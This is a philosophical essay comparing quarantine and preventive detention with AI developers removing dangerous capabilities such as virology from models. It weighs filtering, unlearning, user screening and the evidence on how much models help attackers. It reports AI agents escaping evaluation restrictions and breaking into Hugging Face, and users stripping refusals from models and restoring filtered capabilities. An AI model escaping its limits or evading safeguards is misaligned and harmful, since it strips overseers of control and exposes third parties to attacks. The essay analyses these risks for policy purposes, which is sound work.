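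Douglas argues that respect doesn't always require the state to treat people differently from dangerous animals. The centre barrier on a highway prevents head-on collisions without appealing to drivers' judgement, and it would work equally well if animals were driving, yet it doesn't insult anyone. A critic could reply that we should consider everything the state does for road safety, including advising tired drivers to take a break. But by that standard, preventive detention combined with therapy is also respectful.

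Perhaps the disrespect lies in the judgement that leads officials to detain someone. But they can detain a person without thinking her incapable of reasoning. Douglas imagines a woman called Arama, who receives a short period of detention and a longer course of therapy. The officials clearly believe she can respond to moral reasons, or they wouldn't offer the therapy. They probably believe she responds to them less reliably than most people, but they might instead think she has an ordinary moral character and faces unusually difficult circumstances.

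Suppose they do judge her to be morally deficient. Acting on that judgement might be disrespectful if it were false or poorly supported, but sometimes it will be true and well supported. If we owed it to each other to assume that everyone is about equally responsive to moral reasons, whatever the evidence, that would also rule out ordinary punishment, which rests on the judgement that someone has failed morally. A critic who accepts punishment could apply the principle only to future conduct, so that the state may condemn what someone has done but must not act on a prediction that he will do wrong.

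Douglas tests this version with an example about tax. Suppose very rich people commit more tax fraud than others, partly because some became rich by being unscrupulous. The government therefore concentrates its enforcement on the very rich. It tries to persuade them to pay, but also closes off some of their opportunities for evasion. It is acting on a prediction of wrongdoing, yet it doesn't seem to disrespect the rich.

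The critic could point out that this prediction concerns only taxes. But a prediction about an offender can be just as narrow, such as one about only his sexual conduct. Another possible difference is that people are generally responsible for being very rich, while predictions of crime often rely on age and sex, which nobody chooses. Douglas agrees that such predictions may be unfair. But officials sometimes rely instead on past conduct or declared plans, which offenders are responsible for.

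The obvious remaining difference is that prison does people far more harm than tax enforcement. Douglas replies that if an act is disrespectful because of the judgement behind it, how much harm it does shouldn't matter. He admits that he can't find a version of the principle that permits the tax policy but rules out all preventive detention.

This last reply works only if disrespect depends on motives. Corrado's comparison of detention with a restraining order suggests that it may depend instead on what the person loses. A man kept out of someone else's house loses nothing he had a right to. Similarly, a centre barrier stops drivers only from crossing into oncoming traffic, and the tax policy stops the rich only from evading tax. Detention, by contrast, also takes away a man's freedom to walk down Main Street, visit a friend and live with his family. It is reasonable to think that the state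 may stop him from committing the wrong it expects, but has no right to take his other freedoms while he can still decide to behave well.

Quarantine and preventive detention both stop people from doing innocent things, such as walking down the street. A person with a highly contagious disease can't do these things without endangering others, but an offender can. This seems the best defence of the ordinary view that quarantine is easier to justify. It gives the offender a stronger complaint than the infected person has, but that complaint need not always prevail. If six of ten people really will commit murder, the danger to their victims may still outweigh it. The defence is also weaker wherever an infected person could go about safely by taking precautions.

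Douglas concedes that preventive detention may usually be worse than quarantine, since all four of the arguments he rejected quickly may hold in typical cases. He also accepts that preventive detention may be disrespectful when officials exaggerate someone's moral failings or rely on facts for which that person isn't responsible, and that he may have overlooked an argument for the hard claim.

### Quarantine as a model for criminal justice

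The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso use the comparison to defend confining dangerous offenders while rejecting punishment. They deny that people have the kind of free will that could make them deserve to suffer for what they do. Farina, Lavazza and Levin (2023), in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, explain that on this view criminal behaviour comes from genes, environment and other causes outside the offender's control. The offender is no more to blame than someone who carries a disease, but society may confine either to protect itself. Pereboom and Caruso justify this by appealing to a right of self-defence. *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism* (2023) emphasises that Caruso's justification isn't consequentialist, meaning it doesn't rest simply on producing the best overall results.

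Because this right permits only as much force as protection requires, the state must use the least restrictive measure that works. It must also try to rehabilitate the people it confines and avoid keeping them in harsh conditions. If rehabilitation fails, the model allows the state to confine a dangerous person indefinitely.

Pereboom and Caruso in effect treat a tendency to commit crimes as a property that a person has. Anyone who believes that offenders choose freely will reject this view. But quarantine doesn't fit it neatly either, because infection often spreads through people's choices. Douglas notes that some infected people will endanger others only if they have unsafe sex or ignore voluntary limits on their movements. Quarantine also depends on people choosing to comply. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a serious respiratory disease, Toronto placed 13,374 people in quarantine, and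 officials found only 27 who didn't comply.

If we accept quarantine even where infection depends partly on people's choices, we can't rule out confinement for other dangers just because they involve choice. But infected people seldom want to infect anyone, so asking them to stay at home often works. Asking a determined robber to do the same would be pointless, so a state that treats crime like disease would have to rely on compulsion far more than health authorities do.

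Farina and colleagues add that doctors know much better than judges when a person has stopped being dangerous. Quarantine can end when the incubation period is over, or earlier if tests are negative, and they put the reliability of such decisions close to 100 percent. No test can show how long an offender needs to be confined. This is a strong point about release, but quarantine can confine many people who aren't infected. Suppose officials quarantine 100 travellers, two of whom are infected. They confine 98 people needlessly, but two weeks later everyone knows who those 98 were. A man in preventive detention can't show that he would have behaved well outside, so officials may never learn that they were wrong to detain him.

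Some offenders may pose no further danger. In 2004 Vitaly Kaloev killed an air traffic controller whom he blamed for the collision that killed his family. Kaloev had no criminal record and never committed another crime. If the state may confine people only if they are dangerous, it is hard to see what would have justified confining him after the killing. Pereboom has allowed that the state could use fines and limited imprisonment to deter such crimes. Farina and colleagues object that this brings punishment back into a system designed to do without it. Danger of future harm and responsibility for past harm are different reasons for confining someone, and a system based on only one of them will handle some cases badly.

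### Conditions on confinement

The distinction between what people carry and what they choose is one of degree. A person with an airborne disease may infect others before she knows she is ill. Someone with HIV usually has to do something specific to pass it on. A man the police expect to attack a stranger has to form an intention and carry it out. The more a harm depends on further choices, the more chances there are to prevent it by persuasion, treatment or supervision, and the stronger the case for confinement has to be. Most of the conditions people attach to quarantine apply to preventive detention for the same reasons.

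The authorities should have evidence about the individual. Douglas's discussion of respect gives a reason to give more weight to what a person has done or said he will do than to facts such as his age and sex. Even good evidence about a group doesn't show which of its members are dangerous. A health authority may have to rely on group evidence for a few days, when all it knows is that someone was on a particular flight, but such evidence is a poor basis for confining anyone for years.

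The state should also confine someone only when no less restrictive measure will work. Morse includes this requirement in his justification of quarantine, and Pereboom and Caruso apply it to crime. If a restraining order would protect the likely victim, the state does not need to detain the dangerous person. Douglas mentions a related requirement to treat the condition that makes the person dangerous, and suggests that it too might carry over from quarantine to preventive detention.

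Regular review matters more when nobody can say in advance how long the danger will last. The proposal to punish people who refuse to confine themselves called for fairly short terms, after which the state would assess them again. But review is of little use if the detainee has to prove he is no longer dangerous. A Louisiana court found Terry Foucha not guilty by reason of insanity, and his doctors later said he had recovered, but the state still required him to prove he was not dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 1992.

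An end date limits the damage when both prediction and review fail. Quarantine usually has one because incubation periods are finite, whereas preventive detention may last as long as officials remain worried. Corrado cites the case of Stachulak, whom Illinois had charged with an offence that carried less than a year in prison. Instead of prosecuting him, the state had him declared sexually dangerous, and he spent at least five years in a maximum-security institution. A fixed limit will sometimes free a person who is still dangerous, a risk accepted by those who share Morse's view that liberty is worth some loss of public safety.

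Corrado's main condition is compensation. If you destroy a man's gun to stop him from shooting you, you owe him nothing, because he could have avoided the loss by not attacking you. If you break his gun by using it as a hammer to save your dam, you owe him a new one. Detaining someone who has not yet done anything wrong is more like using the gun as a hammer, because he loses his freedom for other people's safety. Corrado thinks it is fair for the people who benefit to pay, and that having to pay would make them less likely to detain someone without good reason.

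## Whether a model's capability is a danger it carries or a choice someone else makes

A health authority can isolate an infected traveller without calling her a bad person. A developer would like to delete a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses in the same spirit, without accusing its customers of anything. The argument has four steps:

1. When a danger comes from something a person or thing carries, we may reduce it by acting on the carrier, without judging anyone's character.
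2. A latent capability is something the model carries.
3. Removing the capability acts only on the model.
4. So a developer can remove the capability without making any judgement about users.

Anyone who accepts quarantine accepts the first step of the argument, at least when no milder measure would work. But the conclusion is ambiguous, because a "judgement about users" could mean a judgement about one person's character or an estimate of what a large group will do. Health officials can quarantine a traveller without judging her character, but they need to know how the disease spreads and how many people she would meet. Similarly, the argument at best lets a developer remove a capability without accusing anyone. The developer still has to estimate how much misuse there would be, because if nobody would misuse the model, removal would have drawbacks and no benefit.

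### What the model carries

There is good evidence that a capability can belong to the model itself. Anthropic and AE Studio built experimental models with removable compartments, and deleting the virology compartment removed the capability about as effectively as never training on virology. Nothing else had changed, so the capability must have been in the weights. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text and did not measure how well they performed real tasks. They also warn that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Such a capability would still belong to the model, but the developer couldn't remove it without damaging something else.

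A woman with an airborne disease passes Morse's test for pure quarantine because she can infect people whatever she chooses to do. The danger of misuse fails this test, because a model's stored weights harm nobody unless someone runs the model, asks it for help, obtains materials and carries out an attack.

Removing a dangerous capability from a model differs from preventive detention in who makes the harmful choice. A dangerous offender would make that choice himself, whereas a model has the capability and someone else chooses to misuse it.

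| Case | What carries the danger | Whose choice the harm depends on | Who bears the cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne disease | The patient | Nobody's | The patient |
| Expected crime | The offender | The offender's | The offender |
| Misuse of a model | The model | A user's | Everyone who wanted to use the capability |

On the scale from infection to crime, misuse of a model is close to crime. The important difference from detention, shown in the last column, is that preventing misuse need not confine the person who would do the harm, or anyone else.

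### Why "dangerous" is a relational term

We can find out what a model can do by studying it, but to judge whether it is dangerous we also have to know who will use it, what materials they can get and what defences they will face. Danger is relative to these circumstances, just as a suitcase is too heavy only for a particular person or aeroplane.

*Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, notes that we don't usually explain a fire by saying that there was oxygen in the room. But we might if someone had kept oxygen out because the room contained a highly reactive material. Oxygen is a hazard only in the second room, though it is the same gas in both.

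Some invented numbers show how this applies to a model. Suppose ten users want to release a pathogen, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. It then adds

10 × (3 − 1) / 10,000 = 0.002

expected attacks. If suppliers of laboratory materials start checking their customers and this halves both chances, the model adds only 0.001. If the number of malicious users doubles instead, it adds 0.004. The weights are identical in every case.

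The danger from an infection also depends on who is exposed, since a person with measles poses little danger to people who are all immune. So this point doesn't by itself show that models differ from diseases, but it weakens the argument from quarantine. If the danger depends on several things, a developer can't justify changing the model merely by pointing out that it has the capability. Checking who buys laboratory materials, or developing a vaccine, might reduce the same danger with less burden on users.

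The danger can also change after release. A new vaccine would make some knowledge of viruses less dangerous, while cheaper laboratory equipment might make it more so. The developer of a closed model can respond to either change, but a developer that has already made the weights public can't take them back if the danger grows.

### What removal takes from users

Removing a capability from a model avoids the most serious objection to detaining dangerous people. Morse observes that people accept many limits on liberty for the common good but especially fear the state's power to confine dangerous people. On the usual view, a model has no liberty to lose, and deleting some of its neurons doesn't confine anyone.

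Removing a capability also affects the model's users. A virologist who would have used the model to design a vaccine loses some help. She keeps her freedom, and she may never have had a right to that help, since a company can usually decide what to put in its products. Her complaint is stronger if she paid for the model and built her work around it before an update removed the capability.

The virologist might also complain that the developer is treating her as a suspect. The legal scholar Denise Meyerson, whom Douglas quotes, objects that preventive measures treat people who can choose not to cause harm as "predictable objects". A man could reasonably make this complaint if officials detained him because they expected him to attack someone. But the developer hasn't made any such prediction about the virologist. It expects only that a few people out of a very large number will misuse the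 model, and it can expect this without suspecting her.

Douglas's centre barrier supports this reply, because it restricts every driver without singling anyone out. Similarly, airlines lock cockpit doors because of hijackers, and passengers don't take the lock as an accusation. This suggests that the reply also applies when the worry is malice, as it is for the developer, and not just the accidents that barriers mainly prevent.

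Douglas distinguishes between the judgement that motivates an act and the message the act sends, either of which might be disrespectful. The judgement behind removal doesn't seem disrespectful, because it isn't about any particular user. The message depends partly on how the developer handles the removal. It is hardly insulting to state publicly that the general version lacks advanced virology because a few people might misuse it. Leaving the knowledge in and training the model to answer each of the virologist's questions with a warning about weapons comes much closer to treating her as a suspect. In this respect, removal may be more respectful than refusal training.

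The barrier is a less convincing comparison when we consider what is lost. Drivers have no good reason to cross into oncoming traffic, so the barrier takes away almost nothing of value. Removing virology from a model is more like building a barrier that also closes the turning to a hospital. Drivers still couldn't say the highway authority had insulted them, but they could complain about the longer journey, and the authority would have to show the barrier prevented enough accidents to justify that journey.

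So the argument from quarantine supports the modest conclusion that a developer can remove a capability from everyone's model without judging any individual. The developer still needs reason to think that the danger is serious and that removal is worth what users lose. If it later restores the capability for trusted users, it will have to judge individuals.

### Whether the misuser's choice clears the supplier

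An opponent of removal can accept all this and still argue that the developer has no duty to act. If a man uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, he is responsible for the harm because he freely chose to attack. The developer supplied a tool that he could have used for something else.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a person who creates a situation is normally not responsible if someone else, acting independently, exploits it through a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention". Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, describes how the House of Lords adopted the principle in the case of a man who died after injecting himself with a drug that the defendant had supplied. The defendant had not pressured him, and the man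 could have decided not to inject, so the judges didn't treat the defendant as the cause of the injection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out when Anglo-American law treats a later person's act as breaking the chain of causation. The later person's motive must not come from the earlier person, and nobody may have coerced him. He usually has to intend the harm, though recklessness is sometimes enough. He must also be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and people who are very drunk. The man who attacks the hospital probably meets all these conditions. A user who carelessly damages a neighbour's network while using a model to test his own does not, because negligence isn't enough to break the chain. The opponent's argument therefore applies to malicious misuse but not to accidents.

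Hart and Honoré's view also has some support from experimental psychology, and most of us do seem to look for the person who chose the harm. Summers draws on this research in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* and concludes that their principle of choice is empirically well founded.

You can have good reason to prevent something that would be someone else's fault. If you leave your ladder against a neighbour's wall and a burglar climbs it, the burglary is his crime, but you still had good reason to take the ladder down. Glanville Williams, a legal scholar who defended Hart and Honoré's approach to causation, accepted that the approach isn't a scientific theory and that we can study the causes of human behaviour. A developer can likewise believe that the attacker alone would be to blame and still expect more attacks if it publishes the model.

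The philosopher Joel Feinberg also doubted that a later person's free choice always relieves the earlier person of responsibility. He thought that the more predictable someone's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if it is voluntary. He also considered how strongly the earlier person had pushed the later one to act.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies his view to an English case in which a woman poured acid over a former lover. After long and constant pain, he asked doctors in Belgium for euthanasia, and they agreed. He decided carefully, and nobody forced the doctors to help, but the article argues that the woman caused his death because only the ruin of his life could have brought him to that decision. The Court of Appeal wanted the jury to consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not convict her of murder, so in practice,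 giving someone an overwhelming reason to act may not be enough to be held responsible for what they do.

Feinberg's two considerations conflict when we apply them to a model. The developer doesn't push the attacker to do harm, since the attacker already wants to. But the developer can expect some misuse because there are so many users. The developer may still have no reason to expect it from any one of them, and it isn't obvious that expecting some misuse overall should count as much as knowing how a particular person will react.

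Foreseeability matters however we answer this question. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that a result can be a reason not to do something only if the person could be expected to foresee it. If testers have shown that a model can break into hospital networks, the developer has a reason to do something about it before release, regardless of whom a court would blame afterwards.

The developer's strongest reply is that it has only given the attacker an opportunity. According to *Causation in the Law*, someone who gives another person a reason to act bears more of the risk of that act than someone who only provides an opportunity. If a police officer investigating a burglary steals the householder's wallet, the burglar gave him the opportunity, but we wouldn't normally hold the burglar responsible for the officer's theft.

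Giving someone the opportunity to do harm is sometimes enough to make you responsible for it. The same entry describes a case in which a government department took young offenders to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. The department was responsible for the damage. The vandalism was predictable, and the offenders' youth made their choice less likely to break the chain of causation. A developer doesn't have custody of its users, most of whom are adults, so this case can't establish a general duty to control them. But it does show that people aren't excused simply because someone else did the damage.

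A better comparison is with people who sell dangerous things. A shop that sells kitchen knives doesn't have to investigate its customers, although one of them may stab somebody. We expect much more care from a shop that sells dynamite. Customers choose freely in both cases, so freedom of choice can't explain the difference. The care we expect depends on how much harm one customer could do, how much the product would help him do it, and how much precautions would burden everyone else. If a customer's choice were always enough to relieve the supplier of responsibility, the dynamite seller wouldn't have to consider any of these factors.

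A supplier can also breach a duty before any harm occurs. *Causation in the Law* points out that some legal rules prohibit the mere possession of firearms, whatever happens afterwards. A dealer who should have checked a buyer fails in his duty when he hands over the gun without checking, even if the buyer never uses it. A duty to remove a model's most dangerous capabilities could work the same way. It would concern what the developer knew and did before release, so nobody would need to decide whether a later attacker had broken the chain of causation.

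Such a duty would have limits. In a UK Supreme Court case, an unlicensed and uninsured man was driving carefully when a driver who was high on heroin swerved into his path and died. The crash wouldn't have happened if the unlicensed man had stayed at home, but the court held that he hadn't caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with the way he drove. *Novus Actus and Beyond* draws from this the principle that people are responsible only when their conduct creates the kind of risk that the rule they broke was meant to prevent. On that principle, wrongly leaving dangerous virology in a model wouldn't make a developer responsible for a fraudster who uses the model to write emails.

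A developer could also argue that its model made no difference, which may be a better defence than the attacker's free choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people are usually not liable for a harm that would have happened without them, or whose probability they didn't increase. If an equally capable model is already available to download, publishing another may add little danger. An exception is when two people each do enough to cause the same harm. If two arsonists' fires reach a house together, and either fire alone would have burned it down, both arsonists are liable. By analogy, if two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, neither can use the other's model as an excuse.

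The misuser's choice is therefore a good reason to blame him most, but it doesn't show that the developer may ignore a serious danger it can foresee, especially if it could reduce that danger with little loss to other users.

### A culture, a chemistry set and a manual

Three simpler cases can help us decide how to think about a filtered model.

The first case is a culture of airborne bacteria in a laboratory dish. If the dish cracks, the bacteria may infect whoever is in the room, even if everyone there means well. The laboratory can seal or destroy the culture without judging its staff's intentions. This case best fits the argument from quarantine.

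A model is like a bacterial culture in that one copy can become many. If one person obtains the weights, millions may soon have them. But bacteria multiply by themselves, whereas people normally copy the weights and decide what to do with them. So when the danger is misuse, even an unfiltered model isn't much like the culture, and a filtered one resembles it less.

A company might sell a chemistry set without one reagent because that reagent would let a buyer make an explosive. Children can still do the other experiments, and the company hasn't accused them of anything. A buyer who wants the explosive has to find the reagent elsewhere, and its seller may ask questions. With filtering, too, harm still depends on someone's choice, and the amount of protection depends on how hard it is to obtain what was removed.

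The comparison fails because reagents are physical things. Each buyer who wants to make the explosive needs his own supply, but one person who trains a filtered model on the missing subject can share the result with everyone. Removing one reagent also leaves the others unchanged, whereas filtering out virology may make a model worse at related subjects.

A filtered model is most like a technical manual printed without one chapter. Most readers can use the rest, but a reader who finds the missing chapter can put it back and copy the restored manual for other people. Similarly, someone can fine-tune a filtered model or supply the missing facts in a prompt. An unlearned model is often more like a manual with that chapter's pages glued together, since the information is still there for anyone who can separate them.

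However, a reader whose manual is missing a chapter must work out its contents himself from the other chapters. A sufficiently capable model might do much of this for him, then help him apply the result. Leaving out the chapter therefore protects against people who don't know enough to reconstruct it, but filtering a model's training data protects against them only if the model can't reconstruct the missing material either.

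If the manual is the right comparison, the developer's decision is closer to a publisher's than to a health authority's. A publisher needs a good reason to withhold a chapter from honest readers, though it doesn't have to show that the book is dangerous in itself or that its readers are criminals. The reason is weaker if the same chapter is already in every library.

### When no user chooses the harm

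All three comparisons leave out the possibility that a model does harm when nobody is misusing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping the restrictions on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Two independent research firms also published their findings (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents carried the ability to break into computers, but unlike bacteria escaping from a cracked dish, they pursued goals through many steps, and some declined to take part. On the usual view, a model isn't a responsible person, so the attack wasn't a responsible person's voluntary conduct either. OpenAI chose to run the evaluation with reduced safeguards, but it didn't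 choose the attack. We therefore need a third category, risk from a system's own conduct.

Quarantine is a better analogy for this kind of risk, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. There was no malicious user whose choice might relieve the developer of responsibility. As *Causation in the Law* notes, people can be legally responsible for what a machine they control does, regardless of their own contribution. Removing the model's ability to break into computers would reduce the danger, but so might changing how it behaves. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in such evaluations more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging when the developer controls how its model runs, but much less so when the weights are public.

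## Deciding when the future users are unknown

A developer that is about to publish a model's weights doesn't know who will download them, whereas a health authority knows whom it is quarantining and a court knows whom it is detaining. Some of the people who will eventually misuse the model may not have thought of doing so yet, and a few may still be schoolchildren.

### What confinement takes for granted

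The usual conditions on quarantine and preventive detention depend on there being a particular person to protect from error. The order names her, and the authorities have evidence about her, even if only that she sat on a certain flight. She can ask for a hearing to dispute the evidence, officials can review the order later, and it expires on a set date.

A developer that removes a capability has no particular person to whom it could give a hearing, because its evidence concerns what the model can do and how people tend to behave. The healthy passengers on a plane are at least on the airline's list, and nobody can join them after take-off, whereas anyone can become a user of a published model at any time.

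This is mostly not an injustice, because hearings protect people from false claims about them, and removal involves no claim about the virologist who loses a tool. But she may think the developer has overestimated the danger or underestimated the loss to her field, and nobody has to listen to her. A developer could partly make up for this by publishing its reasons and asking scientists to comment before it trains the model.

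Removal does, however, compare better than open-weight release on review and end dates. A developer can review its decision to remove a capability and put the capability back. If it publishes the capability in open weights, it can't set an end date for that decision, and a review would come too late to change anything.

### Screening users one by one

If the developer of a closed model tries to screen out malicious users, it may flag far more innocent users than malicious ones. Suppose 10 of its 10 million users are malicious, and the screen is right 99 percent of the time about both groups. The screen will flag about 10 malicious users and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others, which is about 100,000 people. A flagged user has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious.

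| How often the screen is right | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 10 | about 10 |

In the estimates Corrado cited, preventive detention held at least one harmless person for every real offender, and many people found even that ratio disturbing. To match a ratio of one to one, this screen could make only one mistake in a million. Flagging someone is much milder than locking him up, though. If a flag leads only to a few extra questions, a company might accept 100,000 flags, but it would need a way to tell from the answers who was malicious.

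Developers find it difficult to judge the purpose of a user's work even when they can read everything the user has written. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's Claude models, or tried to, for research that could support biological weapons. In one, a grant application proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Scientists may also not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

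Another account belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so even a correct judgement about the account would not have been about any one person. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields.

Better screening would not help with people who form an intention to misuse the model later, since there is nothing yet to detect. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't screen anyone.

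### Weighing the whole class

An insurer can't say which of its customers will crash their cars, but it can estimate how many will. A developer can try to make the same kind of estimate about its users. Let m be the number of malicious users and d the amount by which removal would lower each one's chance of success. H is the harm from one successful attack, and r is the share of malicious users who would regain the capability anyway. On the other side, n is the number of legitimate users and b is what each of them would lose on average. The developer should remove the capability if

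m × d × H × (1 − r) > n × b.

The left side is the expected harm that removal prevents. It includes 1 − r because removal doesn't hinder anyone who gets the capability back. The right side is the total loss to legitimate users.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 10 malicious users, an attack would cause $10 billion in harm, and a million legitimate users would lose $20 each.

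| d | r | Expected harm prevented | Loss to legitimate users | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | $10 million | $20 million | Keep |
| 0.001 | 0 | $100 million | $20 million | Remove |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | $10 million | $20 million | Keep |

With r at zero, removal becomes worthwhile when d exceeds 0.0002, or 2 chances in 10,000. Few people could say with confidence whether d is above or below that for a real model. The last row shows why a developer can't settle the ethical question before the technical one. If nine out of ten attackers can undo the removal, legitimate users lose just as much, but the public gets only a tenth of the protection. At d = 0.001, removal stops being worthwhile once more than 80 percent of attackers can regain the capability.

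The inequality treats all attackers alike, but those who can restore a capability are probably the most skilled, and so the most likely to succeed with it. The developer should therefore give them more weight than their share of attackers. Losses that average 20 dollars may also be very uneven. If a thousand virologists lose 20,000 dollars each and nobody else loses anything, the total is the same, but the virologists have a much stronger complaint, and the developer has more reason to look for a way to give the capability back to them alone.

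Many of the people an attack would harm will never have used the model, so they bear some of the risk without getting any of the benefit. Someone who thinks this is unfair, or that very large disasters are worse than their expected cost in dollars suggests, will want to remove the capability even when the harm and benefit of keeping it are about equal.

### Evidence on whether models help attackers

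The best evidence about d comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

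Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without. Models did seem to help with parts of the work, because the completion rate was higher among people with access on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models reduce the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

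The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

To turn these results into a value for d, we need an attacker's chance of success without the model, which the trial couldn't measure. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, and suppose the ratio for a typical task also holds for a whole attack. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds 0.00004, and multiplying it by 2.62 adds 0.00016. Both are below the 0.0002 at which the decision changes in the example, so the developer should keep the capability. But if the attacker starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the same ratios add 0.0004 and 0.0016, and the developer should remove it. The same modest ratio adds much more to the chance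 of success of someone who was already fairly competent, and the trial studied only novices.

The trial also studied models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. On the other hand, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

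### Evidence on the other quantities

To estimate m, developers can count the misuse they catch. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This suggests that m is well above zero for computer intrusion, but one operator can hold many accounts, and Anthropic can't count people it didn't catch or people who downloaded and used another developer's model.

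The numbers for biology are smaller and harder to interpret. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

Researchers who study terrorism disagree about how much AI matters. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable methods to sophisticated ones. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks.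 None of this had yet led to an attack on the catastrophic scale AI companies warn about.

These two accounts are fairly consistent, because Boko Haram was using AI mainly to get better at familiar kinds of violence. If other groups are similar, m may be large for knowledge of explosives and very small for knowledge of how to engineer a virus. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate of m for each capability it considers removing.

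The number can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are, much like the division used here. It concludes that more frequent wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm. It gives its estimates in phrases such as "realistic possibility" rather than numbers, and it stresses that the uncertainty is greatest for biological attacks.

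Nobody has observed H for the attacks that worry developers most. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) ask how the first such attack might happen and make nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that they count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. They took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. The thresholds are minimums for counting an attack as major, not estimates of how bad it would be.

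Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but he is less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and no major incident has occurred. His view is an informed judgement about a plausible course of events, so it can't be used to estimate how often attacks will happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why that is so hard to estimate. Many of the possible harms have never happened, analysts may not have thought of some of them, and people tend to judge future risks only by past experience. Carpenter and colleagues propose that analysts systematically generate and refine scenarios alongside the quantitative work.

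Experiments on recovery costs help estimate r. Some researchers have restored a filtered capability for less than $100 of computing, but nobody knows how many would-be attackers would try. The share could also jump if one person publishes a restored model. Casper says users have trained the refusals out of about 15,000 models available on Hugging Face. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work than that, but plenty of people are evidently willing to modify models and give them away. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may also help users re-create capabilities that developers filtered out or withheld.

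There is much less evidence about b, but Anthropic's cases show that the loss can be real. One researcher used Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and antidepressants, and the same methods could have produced paralysing agents. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. Removing all knowledge of toxins from a model would hinder researchers who work on such treatments, but no one has measured how much.

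### When one choice cannot be undone

On the precautionary view, even without better estimates, a developer should leave out any capability that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. The best argument for this is that a developer that wrongly withholds a capability can add it later, but one that wrongly publishes it can't take it back.

Another invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people will use a published model for ten years, and in that time a certain capability would bring legitimate users 20 million dollars of benefit. Misuse would cost 10 million dollars if d is low and 100 million dollars if d is high. The developer doesn't know whether d is low or high, but a year of testing would reveal it.

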